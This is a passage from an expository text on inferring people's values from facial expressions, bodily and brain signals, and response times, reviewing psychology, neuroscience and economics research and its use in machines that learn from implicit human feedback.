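Whether observers judge an emotion correctly depends partly on how closely facial expressions match feelings. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise each have a characteristic expression, which people everywhere share because it evolved. People also learn "display rules", customs about when to hide or exaggerate what they feel. In a study published in 1971, Ekman and Wallace Friesen read short stories to Fore people in New Guinea who had had little contact with outsiders. The listeners mostly matched each story to the photograph of a face that Ekman and Friesen expected, though they had trouble telling fear from surprise.

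That study is evidence that people in different cultures associate similar facial expressions with similar situations, but it does not show how often frightened people make the face in the photograph.

Alan Fridlund, another psychologist, argues that facial displays are tools for influencing other people. On his view, a smile is closer to an invitation than to a readout of happiness. In *Sociality of Solitary Smiling* (1991), he measured the activity of people's smiling muscles while they watched a pleasant film. They smiled more when they believed a friend was watching the same film in another room than when they were simply alone, though they reported being about equally happy. Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda found something similar among gold medallists at the 1992 Olympics. The medallists seldom smiled during the ceremony except when they were interacting with officials and the public,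 although they had presumably just got what they had wanted for years.

Ekman's supporters can reply that display rules already allow for an audience, and that a film may be more enjoyable when a friend is watching too. Fridlund can reply that people who smile when alone are imagining company. These replies mean that few observations could refute either view, but an observer who wants to infer values still has to choose between them. If Ekman is right, the observer should correct the woman's smile for politeness and treat the rest as evidence of how she feels about Leeds. If Fridlund is right, her smile is an action like any other, and therefore part of her policy. It may then be excellent evidence that she wants to stay on good terms with her manager without being evidence about Leeds.

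In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research and concluded that people smile when happy, frown when sad and scowl when angry more often than they would by chance. But expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal between cultures, between situations and even between people in the same situation. The same movements can also express different emotions or none, as when someone scowls while concentrating.

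To infer anger from a scowl, an observer needs to know how often people scowl when they are angry and how often they scowl when they are not. Suppose people are angry a tenth of the time, and scowl in 30 per cent of their angry moments and 10 per cent of their other moments. Three-quarters of all scowls would then come from people who are not angry.

*Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combines studies that measured both emotions and facial expressions. People feeling an emotion showed the full expression that Ekman's theory predicts only about 13 per cent of the time, or 23 per cent if partial expressions counted. The strength of the emotion correlated with the strength of the expression at about 0.3. These figures may understate the connection, because emotions in a laboratory are often mild and few people produce a textbook expression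 in full. Researchers also usually learn what participants feel by asking them, so these tests of facial expressions depend on self-reports.

Ong and his colleagues note that very good and very bad events can produce similar facial expressions, so intense emotions are not necessarily easier to read than mild ones. In the best-known demonstration, Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012) showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. Viewers could not tell winners from losers by the face alone, but they could when they saw the body.

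Observers can also use the situation. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* gives a formula that Ong and colleagues proposed in 2015 for combining a situation s with a face f to infer an emotion e:

P(e | s, f) ∝ P(e | s) × P(e | f) / P(e)

Suppose a man smiles after losing his wallet. He must be either happy or sad, and the two emotions are equally common in general. If the loss alone makes sadness 90 per cent likely and the smile alone makes happiness 80 per cent likely, the formula gives a 69 per cent probability that he is sad. This is reasonable, but the 90 per cent figure assumes that people want to keep their wallets. An observer who uses the situation to recognise an emotion has already assumed something about the person's reward, and so can't treat the emotion as independent evidence about that reward.

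### Teaching a machine with faces

A machine that learns from people's reactions may not need to know their exact emotions. If it can tell good events from bad ones, it can learn which actions to repeat. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) connected a camera to a program that classified a user's expression as positive or negative while a machine explored a maze. The machine treated the result as a score of +1 or −1, so when the program misread a face, a positive reaction could be scored as −1.

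Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, used people's own judgements of a computer character's behaviour to interpret their facial expressions. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained the character to play a version of Super Mario by pressing keys to mark its behaviour as good or bad. The researchers filmed the visitors and later trained a program to predict the keypresses from their faces. Some visitors had been told that their expressions would also help to teach the character, though in fact only the keypresses did. These visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions, which made their keypresses easier to predict. Fridlund would expect this, because they believed that their expressions would affect what the character learned.

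In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted reactions from people who were not trying to teach. They paid 17 participants, mostly computer science students, according to how well a simulated taxi performed. Each participant started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. It was programmed to switch at random between pursuing passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so it often made mistakes. Participants sat in an isolated room and knew only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

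The six researchers first tested whether they could interpret the faces themselves. They watched a recording of each participant beside the game, with coloured shapes hiding what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guesses. The mean score was 0.21, which means the judges ordered about 60 per cent of pairs correctly. The best judge scored 0.57, or about 78 per cent of pairs, and was the only one who did significantly better than chance after the researchers corrected for testing six people. One judge did slightly worse than chance.

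Smiles were common but were not closely associated with either good or bad events, although several earlier projects had treated every smile as approval. Nods were more closely associated with good events, and frowns with bad ones. Both typically started about a second and a half after the event. The faces of people who had lost $1 looked much like those of people who had lost $5.

The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the payment from a few seconds of facial and head movements. On recordings not used in training, it ranked the objects significantly better than chance. It could not learn to predict other things, such as whether the taxi had made the best available move. The network could therefore learn people's reactions to the taxi's results, but not to the quality of its decisions.

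In a live test, the taxi used the network to learn from ten new people as they watched. It earned more than a randomly driven taxi in nine sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that would lead to the best behaviour. The researchers also applied a modified version of the network to 14 of the original participants as they watched a robot arm sort rubbish. The arm earned them $2 for putting a can in the recycling bin and lost them $1 for any other object. After averaging over the participants, the network ranked eight of the robot's movements with a τ of 0.70. This is promising for a network trained on a different task, but the result came from few movements and from people whose faces were already in the training data.

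### What the payments assume

To train the network, Cui and colleagues had to label each event as good or bad for the person watching. They used the payments as labels, which assumes that the participants wanted the money. If all 17 had hated money, the same faces and payments would have produced the same network, with the same score in every test that used payments as the correct answer.

Students presumably prefer more money to less, but it is harder to accept that they wanted nothing else. A student might enjoy watching the taxi crash and smile each time, even though it cost him $5. The network would then learn either that his smile means something bad or that it means nothing, and the record of what he values would omit his enjoyment. The game show gives some reason to suspect that people have motives besides money. A contestant who cared only about money would always steal, but Houlihan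 and colleagues note that real contestants split about half the time.

The researchers tried to make participants care about the taxi. They handed out poker chips to make gains and losses feel real, and let participants choose a vehicle, although the choice changed only its appearance. When the pandemic closed their laboratory to participants, they ran the live test with friends at home and dropped the payments. The fairly good results suggest that people's reactions can be useful even without a financial incentive, but the researchers had to assume that their unpaid friends wanted the taxi to pick up passengers.

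The assumption is harder to defend outside the experiment. Given a film of the smoker lighting a cigarette, the network would interpret her expression as a reaction to winning or losing a few dollars. She might frown because she hates smoking, because the lighter won't work, or because someone is filming her. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people outside the laboratory attend to other things, and that anyone who knows a machine is learning from their face can deliberately mislead it.

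Some researchers have since tried signals that people find harder to control. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that learned from decoded brain signals to move objects around obstacles. It performed about as well as an arm given frequent rewards designed by the researchers, and better than one given rewards only rarely. But the researchers had chosen the task, so they already knew what counted as success.

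## Signals from the body and the brain

Observers who find that politeness shapes what people say, and that social situations shape their facial expressions, turn to signals from inside the body, such as sweating palms. Almost anyone can fake a smile, but few people can stop their palms from sweating when they are being watched. People don't choose these signals, so they aren't deliberate behaviour either.

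These signals are harder to fake than a smile, but people can still fake some of them. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) trained people who had committed a mock crime to bite their tongues, press their toes to the floor or count backwards by sevens at chosen moments during a lie-detector test, and about half of them beat the test.

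Even a signal that nobody could fake would remove only one source of error in inferring a person's values. The doctor could be sure that the smoker was not faking her racing pulse to be polite, but he would still have to work out what it meant.

### What each instrument records

| Signal | What the instrument records | What the signal mostly follows |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | how easily a weak current crosses the skin, which depends on sweat | arousal |
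| Heart rate | the time between beats | exertion, arousal and, in some experiments, whether a picture is pleasant |
| Pupil size | the width of the pupil on camera | light, arousal and mental effort |
| EEG error potential | a brief change in voltage at the scalp after a mistake | surprise, and noticing that something went wrong |
| fMRI | blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, a few seconds late | different things in different regions |

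Arousal here means how stirred up a person is, pleasantly or not. Psychologists contrast it with valence, which is whether the feeling is good or bad. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* summarises research in which skin conductance and pupil size followed arousal, while heart rate and facial muscles followed valence. But heart rate is hard to interpret as a sign of valence, because the heart tends to slow briefly when someone looks at an unpleasant photograph and races when the unpleasant thing is physically present.

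Unlike a smile, a pure arousal signal shows how strongly a person feels about something but not whether he likes it. Suppose a man's palms sweat in proportion to how strongly he feels about a drink, so that sweat = |R(drink)|. He would sweat equally whether he scored tea at 0.6 or −0.6, so even an observer who knew this interpretation model perfectly could not learn from the sweat whether he likes or dislikes tea. The sweat would still show that he cares, which rules out the empty reward that scores everything at 0.

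Error potentials look more promising, since a mistake is normally something a person didn't want, but a closely related potential that follows news of an outcome can also appear when the news is good. In *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*, Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013) led people to expect either money or a painful shock. The potential appeared when either one failed to arrive, so a machine that treated it as disapproval would wrongly conclude that people disliked being spared pain.

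Surprise affects signals from deeper in the brain too. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from monkeys' dopamine cells, which release a chemical that other brain cells respond to. The cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a light announced the juice, the cells fired at the light instead of the juice, although the monkey presumably liked juice as much as before. To tell from such a signal how much the monkey values juice, an observer has to know what the monkey expected.

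### Does each emotion have its own bodily pattern?

A combination of bodily measurements might identify an emotion even if no single one can. Anger might produce one pattern of pulse, sweat and breathing, and fear another. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, call this the fingerprint hypothesis. In the alternative, which they call the population hypothesis, the body prepares for whatever the situation requires. An angry person may shout, cry, freeze or laugh, and each of these needs a different supply of blood and oxygen.

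Researchers pooled 202 laboratory studies that provoked emotions in healthy adults and measured their bodily responses. Average responses increased for 59.4 per cent of the measurements, so emotions clearly affect the body. But the pattern of responses did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses also varied considerably between studies of the same emotion, and the method of provoking it, such as showing a film or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of this variation.

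According to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, an earlier review of 134 studies by the psychologist Sylvia Kreibig found that most studies of anger agreed on the direction of the change, including a faster heart rate. This doesn't contradict the later review, because a pulse that reliably rises in anger doesn't identify anger if it also rises in fear.

Those who think each emotion has its own bodily fingerprint reply that a film clip in a laboratory is too weak to produce a proper emotion. That may be true, but it makes their hypothesis hard to test. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* offers them some support, since certain bodily states occurred more often during some emotional clips than others. But everyone watched the clips in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the differences.

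Programs said to recognise emotions from the body or brain also depend on which emotions and examples researchers choose. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes how researchers start with a list of emotions, select clips that should evoke the most typical cases of each, and train a program to tell apart the resulting recordings of the body or brain. A program that succeeds with those clips may still fail to recognise the anger of someone who has just missed a flight.

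### Arousal with the wrong cause

People may need a model to interpret their own bodily signals. In 1962, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed that an emotion consists of bodily arousal plus a belief about what caused it. They injected people with either adrenaline or a placebo and put them in a room with an actor who pretended to be either euphoric or angry. If the theory was right, the people given adrenaline should have mistaken its effects for the emotion the actor displayed.

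The evidence for this textbook classic was thin from the start. *Schachter and Singer 1962 The Experiment That Never Happened* (2019), a post on the blog Replication Index, points out that Schachter himself, writing with Ladd Wheeler in 1962, described the differences between adrenaline and placebo as borderline at best. In a further experiment, Schachter and Wheeler showed people an amusing film. Those given adrenaline looked slightly more amused than those given a placebo, but the difference was not statistically significant. The post concludes that the theory never had empirical support.

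That verdict fits the injections better than it fits later work, which used more ordinary sources of arousal. Marin, Schober and colleagues (2017), in *Misattribution of musical arousal increases sexual attraction towards opposite-sex faces in females*, mention an experiment in which people leaving a roller coaster rated a stranger's photograph as more attractive than people waiting to board did. In another experiment, hearing either a comedy tape or a description of a mutilation made people like an attractive woman more and an unattractive one less.

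The music studies have conflicting results. Marin and colleagues reported that arousing music made faces more attractive to women. Lee and Zaryab (2023), in *The influence of groove on sexual attraction*, found an effect in men but not in women. Each effect appeared in only one sex, and the sex differed between the studies, so the results look more like chance than a general rule of psychology.

Evidence for extending the idea to brain signals is also in doubt. Inzlicht and Al-Khindi reported that people's error potentials shrank when they could blame their anxiety on something they had swallowed. *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors* describes a replication in which this effect did not appear, even among the less anxious participants.

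If people rarely misattribute their arousal, their reports of what excites them are more trustworthy than the theory implied. This doesn't help someone who has only data from a wrist sensor, because the smoker knows she has just climbed the stairs but the sensor doesn't record it.

### Reverse inference

Brain scans seem to give more direct evidence of what people think and feel. In an ordinary imaging experiment, people perform a task while researchers record which brain regions become active. Researchers make a reverse inference when they use activity in a region to infer what a person was thinking or feeling.

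*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) gives two examples directly relevant to values. In one experiment, people could punish players who had cheated them, and effective punishment activated the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In the other, the striatum of mother rats was more active while they suckled pups than after a dose of cocaine, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

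Both inferences would be valid if the striatum responded to reward and to nothing else. Otherwise, how much an active region shows depends on Bayes' theorem:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / [P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)]

Poldrack used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons to estimate how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region that textbooks associate with language, implies that a person is using language.

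| | Comparisons involving language | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 per cent) and 199 of 2,353 others (8.5 per cent), so activity was 2.3 times as likely with language as without it. By the usual convention, a ratio below 3 counts as weak evidence. Seeing the region active should raise a researcher's estimate that language is involved from 50 per cent to 69, or from 20 per cent to 36. Seeing it inactive is even weaker evidence, and would lower an estimate of 50 per cent only to 47.

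The ratio also depends on the size of the region. It was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide at the same spot and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Researchers often use "Broca's area" to mean a fairly large region, so many of their inferences are probably weaker than they look.

Reward may be a better case than language. Ariely and Berns (2010), in *Neuromarketing*, did a similar calculation for the lower part of the striatum and found a ratio of about 9, which would raise an even chance to 90 per cent. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* reports a z-score of 5.39 for the word "reward" at a point in the lower middle of the frontal lobe, using Neurosynth, an online database that links brain locations to words in published articles. This score is good evidence that the link exists but, unlike the ratio, does not measure how strong it is.

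Researchers can also look for patterns across the whole brain instead of single regions. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* does this for emotions, because the regions once thought to produce fear and disgust are neither necessary nor sufficient for feeling them.

More selective patterns of brain activity would strengthen the inference, but they would not show whether the experiments were labeled correctly. A database lists an experiment as a study of "reward" because researchers gave people money or juice and assumed they wanted it.

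### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that the word "reward" also covers two processes that are partly separate in the brain. He calls the pleasure of getting something "liking" and the motivation to pursue it "wanting". He uses quotation marks because either can occur without the animal being aware of it.

To measure liking, Berridge and his colleagues squirt a solution into a rat's mouth and film its reaction. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter liquids, and human babies react in much the same way. To measure wanting, they see how hard or fast the animal works to get something.

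Many scientists once thought that dopamine produced pleasure. In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward*, Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998) describe rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. These rats would have starved beside a full bowl of food, but when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, the rats still licked their lips as normal rats do.

Raising dopamine had the opposite effect. Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards*, studied mice with unusually high dopamine levels. The mice ran to a sweet reward more eagerly than ordinary mice, but showed no more pleasure when they tasted it. Liking depends on different brain chemicals. Peciña and Berridge (2005) found that an opioid drug made rats lick their lips more at sugar when the drug reached one spot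 of about a cubic millimetre. When it reached other parts of the same brain structure, the rats ate more but didn't seem to enjoy the food more.

In two later experiments, rats came to want things they had never enjoyed. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge taught rats to avoid a lever whose appearance meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water. They then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although salt at that strength had never tasted good to them. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) stimulated a part of the amygdala whenever rats approached a rod that gave electric shocks, and the rats kept returning to touch the rod.

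This evidence is strong for rodents but harder to extend to people. Pool and colleagues (2016) reviewed human studies and found that researchers often measured "liking" by asking people how pleasant they expected something to be, which could just as well measure wanting. Still, Berridge and Robinson's account of addiction, in which wanting grows while liking stays the same or fades, describes many smokers rather well.

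Further experiments on rats also cannot settle whether craving or pleasure is the reward when a woman craves a cigarette but hardly enjoys it. An observer who picks the craving will conclude that she gets what she values, while one who picks the pleasure will treat the craving as a fault in her planning. Berridge distinguishes both from an ordinary considered desire, such as her plan to stop by Christmas, which is a third candidate. People who sit up all night with a sick child are not mistaken just because they don't enjoy it, which is a reason to doubt that pleasure is the right choice.

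### Predicting choices from brain activity

The best evidence that brain signals carry information about preferences comes from *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2014). The researchers scanned people's brains while they looked at pictures of snacks, with no decision to make, and later asked them to choose between snacks. They fitted a model that linked the brain responses to the choices, then used it to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. The predictions worked for new snacks and new groups of people, well enough for the researchers to call the approach feasible.

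Governments might use such a method where nobody can observe a choice, as with the birds in the oil ponds. It would avoid some of the problems of asking people hypothetical questions. But the measurements are noisy, and predicting which snack somebody will take is very different from putting a price on a seabird.

Brain activity can reveal things that people don't report. In *Neural Activity During Health Messaging Predicts Reductions in Smoking Above and Beyond Self-Report* (2011), Falk, Berkman and colleagues scanned 28 heavy smokers while they watched advertisements encouraging them to quit. A month later, the researchers measured carbon monoxide in the smokers' breath. Activity in one part of the frontal lobe helped predict who had cut down, even after the researchers accounted for the smokers' stated intentions.

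None of this evidence shows whether a choice reflects what a person wants or a mistake. A scan that predicts a person's choices perfectly gives an observer her policy, meaning the choice she would make in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann had already assumed that the observer knew this policy. The smokers who cut down may have been those who most wanted to, or those the advertisements frightened most. Calibrating the model on choices makes matters worse, because it treats every choice as correct and so cannot detect a mistaken one. If the scan predicts that a participant will take the apple and he takes the crisps, this counts as a failed prediction, though he may equally have failed to choose what he wanted.

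Machines that learn from these signals have the same limitation. In *Visceral Machines* (2019), McDuff and Kapoor recorded the pulse in people's fingers as they drove in a simulator. They trained a network to predict this response from the view of the road, then used the predictions as an extra reward for a program that was learning to drive. The program learned faster and crashed less often during training. McDuff and Kapoor had chosen to treat a stressed pulse as a sign of something bad, which is sensible for driving. But fairground rides that people enjoy can produce a similar pulse, and the same program would learn to avoid them.

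More recent work has concentrated on the brain. The simulated robot arm that learned to steer around obstacles in 2025 relied on error potentials. In *Mapping fNIRS Signals to Agent Performance* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues used a headset that measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull. They recorded 25 people as computer-controlled agents played Flappy Bird, landed a spacecraft or moved objects with a robot arm. A program then tried to judge from the recordings how well the agent was doing, by standards the researchers had again set in advance. When sorting performance into two categories, it scored 67 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. With three categories, it scored 46 per cent. Adding a little data from each new person raised these scores considerably.

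### Would complete access to the brain be enough?

Today's scanners are crude, but we can still ask what a perfect one could do. A useful test is Alice, the poker player who may want to win Bob's money or may be sexually attracted to him. *Poker example (not) deducing someone's preferences* points out that people have good reasons to lie about both poker strategy and sexual desire, so asking her may not help.

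*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* lays her mind open as a short program. It combines two numbers into an estimate of her chance of winning:

chance = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

The first number, h₁, comes from the cards, and the second, h₂, from Bob's behaviour. The weight a says how much the cards count. With invented values of 0.95 for h₁ and 0.2 for h₂, there are four simple Alices:

| Weight a | Rule | Estimated chance | Action | Natural interpretation |
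|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | call if above ½ | 0.95 | call | trusts the cards, wants money |
| 0 | call if below ½ | 0.2 | call | trusts Bob's manner, wants Bob |
| 0 | call if above ½ | 0.2 | fold | trusts Bob's manner, wants money |
| 1 | call if below ½ | 0.95 | fold | trusts the cards, wants Bob |

As before, we can tell the two Alices who call apart by reading the program only if its parts mean what the last column assumes. There is little doubt about h₁, because it rises as her cards get better. But the program shows only that h₂ falls when Bob looks confident. The same program would fit whether Alice takes his confidence as a sign of a strong hand or thinks he is bluffing. If she thinks he is bluffing, a low h₂ means she expects to win, and the Alice in the third row is throwing away a winning hand to please him.

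Armstrong describes the general problem using three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is knowing the agent's policy, and white-box knowledge is knowing the algorithm inside. Labelled white-box knowledge also includes which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm. A perfect brain scanner would give an observer white-box knowledge but not the labels.

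Preferring simple explanations works well for choosing between algorithms but badly for choosing between labels. The simplest labelling may treat "beliefs" and "preferences" as wires that only pass information along, and call the rest of the brain the "action selector". This labelling is a version of the indifferent planner, applied to the parts of a brain.

The best reply is that when a structure is rich enough, few labels for its parts make sense. If Alice's h₂ moved in the right direction each time Bob revealed his cards, it would be perverse to deny that it estimates the strength of his hand. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* tests this idea on a harder case, the word game Codenames. Bob says "aquatic" to make Alice pick the card "Dolphin", and she picks "New York". Her program contains a map of how Bob associates words, and the map gets worse every time she learns something about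 him. Taken on its own, the map could just as well be interpreted as a device for losing. But if it belongs to a larger model of Bob that becomes active whenever she sees or thinks about him, it is more reasonable to say that she is trying to understand Bob and failing.

Armstrong suggests further restrictions of this kind. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and a sudden change in someone's preferences should usually accompany a personal crisis. Each restriction rules out some absurd labellings but is also a normative assumption that does not come from scan data.

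A deeper objection is that the brain may contain no preferences to label. Preferences might be some function of many parts of the brain that onlookers compute but the brain does not. A defender of labels can answer that the idea of a preference is justified because it makes behaviour easier to predict. For example, when two hockey teams change ends, a spectator who knows that each team wants to score in the other's goal can predict how everyone will skate. Armstrong replies that people find it easy to pick out preferences because they are already equipped to see minds in that way, and that a machine without the same equipment might divide the brain quite differently.

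Berridge's research on rats gives the objection some support. Rats have separate brain systems for being drawn to sugar and for enjoying it, and no known system combines the two into how much sugar is worth to the rat. Similarly, a complete diagram of the smoker's brain might show a craving, a faint pleasure and a plan to stop by Christmas, but researchers would still have to decide how much each of them counts.

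## Response times

A host who offers a guest tea or coffee can notice which one the guest picks and how long the choice takes. A quick "tea, please" suggests a stronger preference than the same words after a long pause. This delay, called the response time, takes almost no effort to record. Under one assumption, it can be used to answer a question about preferences that provably can't be answered from choices alone.

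### When people more often choose what they value less

People often make different choices when they face the same options repeatedly. Suppose the guest stays for ten days and takes tea on six mornings and coffee on four. Most hosts would conclude that he prefers tea.

Economists describe such behaviour with a random utility model. Each drink has a fixed value to the guest, u(tea) or u(coffee), but his mood and attention vary. Each morning he acts on a noisy difference in value, v, taking tea if v is positive and coffee if it is negative. The model assumes that the noise averages zero, so the average of v is u(tea) − u(coffee).

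The guest's choices show that v was positive on six mornings, but not how large it was. If tea beat coffee by 1 point on those six mornings and coffee beat tea by 3 points on the other four, v averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so he prefers coffee. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) states the general result, already known to specialists, that choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options without assumptions about the noise.

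Economists usually assume that the noise is symmetric, or as likely to push v up by a given amount as down. If so, a person prefers the option she chooses more often. But symmetry can fail in ordinary cases. In one of the paper's examples, a person can have 1 unit of money for certain or a 1-in-20 chance of 20 units. Her attitude to risk varies, and she takes the safe option 60 per cent of the time. But the gamble can seem far better to her when she feels bold and never seems much worse when she feels cautious, so on average she values it slightly more, by about 0.05 points. An economist who assumed symmetry would conclude that she prefers the safe option, and would find no reason in her choices to doubt it.

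### The chronometric assumption

Alós-Ferrer and his colleagues replace assumptions about the noise with the assumption that people choose faster when the difference in value is larger. Psychologists call this the chronometric effect. The response time is r(|v|), where v is the difference in value and r decreases as |v| increases. The observer doesn't need to know r exactly. The function only has to be continuous and range from very long times for tiny differences to very short times for huge ones.

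*Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) notes that response times often fall as preferences get stronger. Other researchers have found this with favourite colours, gambles, and choices between money now and money later. People therefore spend the most time on the decisions that matter least to them, apparently because close values are hard to tell apart. The effect is well established in perception, where experimenters know the right answer. For example, people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close.

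The evidence about preferences is less direct than the evidence about perception, because researchers can't measure a difference in value the way they measure a difference in brightness. They estimate it from people's ratings or choices. Some assume a particular distribution of noise to do so, which is the kind of assumption that response times are supposed to make unnecessary.

### A test that uses the clock

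Let p now stand for the share of occasions on which a person chooses x over y, rather than for the planner. Let F(x)(t) be the share of her x choices that she makes within t seconds, and F(y)(t) the same for y. The theorem states that if

F(y)(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · F(x)(t) for all t,

then u(x) ≥ u(y) in every random utility model with a chronometric effect that fits the data. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the condition easier to understand. It requires that, for every possible deadline, she chooses x within the deadline at least as often as she chooses y within it.

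The proof is short. The choices she makes within a deadline are those in which v is at least a certain size, s, in either direction, and a shorter deadline means a larger s. The condition therefore requires that differences of at least s in favour of x are at least as common as differences of at least s in favour of y, whatever s is. The average of v can be written as

average of v = ∫₀^∞ [P(v ≥ s) − P(v ≤ −s)] ds

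Since the expression in brackets is never negative, the average can't be negative either.

As an example of the test, suppose that two guests each choose tea 60 per cent of the time and each take 1/|v| seconds to decide.

| | First guest | Second guest |
|---|---|---|
| v when he takes tea (60%) | +1 | +3 |
| v when he takes coffee (40%) | −3 | −1 |
| Average of v | −0.6 (prefers coffee) | +1.4 (prefers tea) |
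| Time to choose tea | 1 second | ⅓ second |
| Time to choose coffee | ⅓ second | 1 second |
| Test at half a second | 1 ≤ 1.5 × 0, false | 0 ≤ 1.5 × 1, true |
| Test at one second | 1 ≤ 1.5 × 1, true | 1 ≤ 1.5 × 1, true |

The first guest fails the test for preferring tea because all his quickest choices are for coffee. The second passes at every deadline, so the host can conclude that he prefers tea. (The published model requires that the values of v have no gaps between them, so these cases are simplified, but the proof above covers them too.)

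A guest who fails the test may still prefer tea on average. If v were +1 on tea mornings and −1.2 on coffee mornings, the average would be +0.12 in favour of tea, but the guest would still choose coffee slightly faster and fail, so the host could not tell which drink the guest prefers. In the gamble example, the person's fastest choices are all for the gamble but she takes the safe option more often, so neither option passes. The economist cannot tell which she prefers, but he avoids the mistake he would have made by assuming symmetry.

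The test is less conservative than this suggests. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it recovers every preference correctly when the noise is symmetric, as it is in most models that economists use. Economists who believe one of those models therefore lose nothing by using the test if the model is correct, and the test may save them from an error if it isn't.

### Predicting choices that nobody has observed

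Response times can also help to compare two options that a person has never had to choose between. Suppose a guest usually chooses tea over water quickly, and usually chooses coffee over water slowly. His preference for tea over water then seems stronger than his preference for coffee over water, so we would expect him to prefer tea to coffee.

It isn't obvious what "quickly" should mean when both choices and times vary. If the noise is symmetric, the right measure is the time limit within which he has chosen tea on half of all occasions, including those when he took water, and not the mean or median of his times for choosing tea. If he takes tea on 80 per cent of occasions, he makes 62.5 per cent of his tea choices within this limit. The shorter the limit, the more he prefers tea to water.

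In 2021, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reported "remarkable prediction accuracy". Their method correctly predicted 80.7 per cent of the snack choices that had not been used to infer preferences, according to *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2023).

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then tried the method on gambles, using two older experiments in which people had made the same choices many times. They inferred each person's preferences from choices that involved one particular gamble and predicted that person's other choices.

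| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Choices per participant | 960 | 200 |
| Correct predictions with response times | 76% | 72% |
| Best standard method | 60% | 59% |

The standard methods assume specific formulas for people's attitudes to risk and for the noise. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani instead predicted how often people would choose each gamble, they had to assume that the noise has the same shape for every pair of gambles. Response times had no consistent advantage in these predictions.

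These are good results, but they do not test the theorem itself, because the predictions relied on symmetric noise. And as with the brain scans of people looking at snacks, correctly predicting what someone will choose doesn't show that the choice is good for them.

### How happy are the people who say they are happy?

Surveys have a similar problem. Suppose 60 per cent of rich people and 50 per cent of poor people say they are happy rather than unhappy. The rich could still be less happy on average if those who say "happy" are only content while the poor who say it are overjoyed. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that almost every published comparison of this kind depends on an assumption about how happiness varies among people who give the same answer. Without such an assumption, a researcher could conclude from a two-answer survey that the rich are happier on average only if every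 rich person said "happy" and every poor person said "unhappy".

*Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) uses response times to relax this requirement. Someone who is very happy should answer "happy" faster than someone who is barely happy. A researcher can conclude that the rich are happier than the poor if, at every point in time, at least as large a share of the rich as of the poor have answered "happy" and no larger a share have answered "unhappy". This assumes that everyone draws the line between the two answers at the same level of happiness, and that speed depends on happiness in the same way for everyone. Liu and Netzer show that the second assumption can be relaxed considerably.

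The researchers tested the chronometric effect in an online survey of about 8,000 people, with seven questions about happiness, preferences, trust and politics. Some participants chose between two answers and others between three. To allow for people who do everything quickly, they compared each person's response times with how long that person took to give their marital status. They also asked everyone to refine each answer, so that someone who had said "rather happy", for instance, could then choose between "very happy" and "moderately happy".

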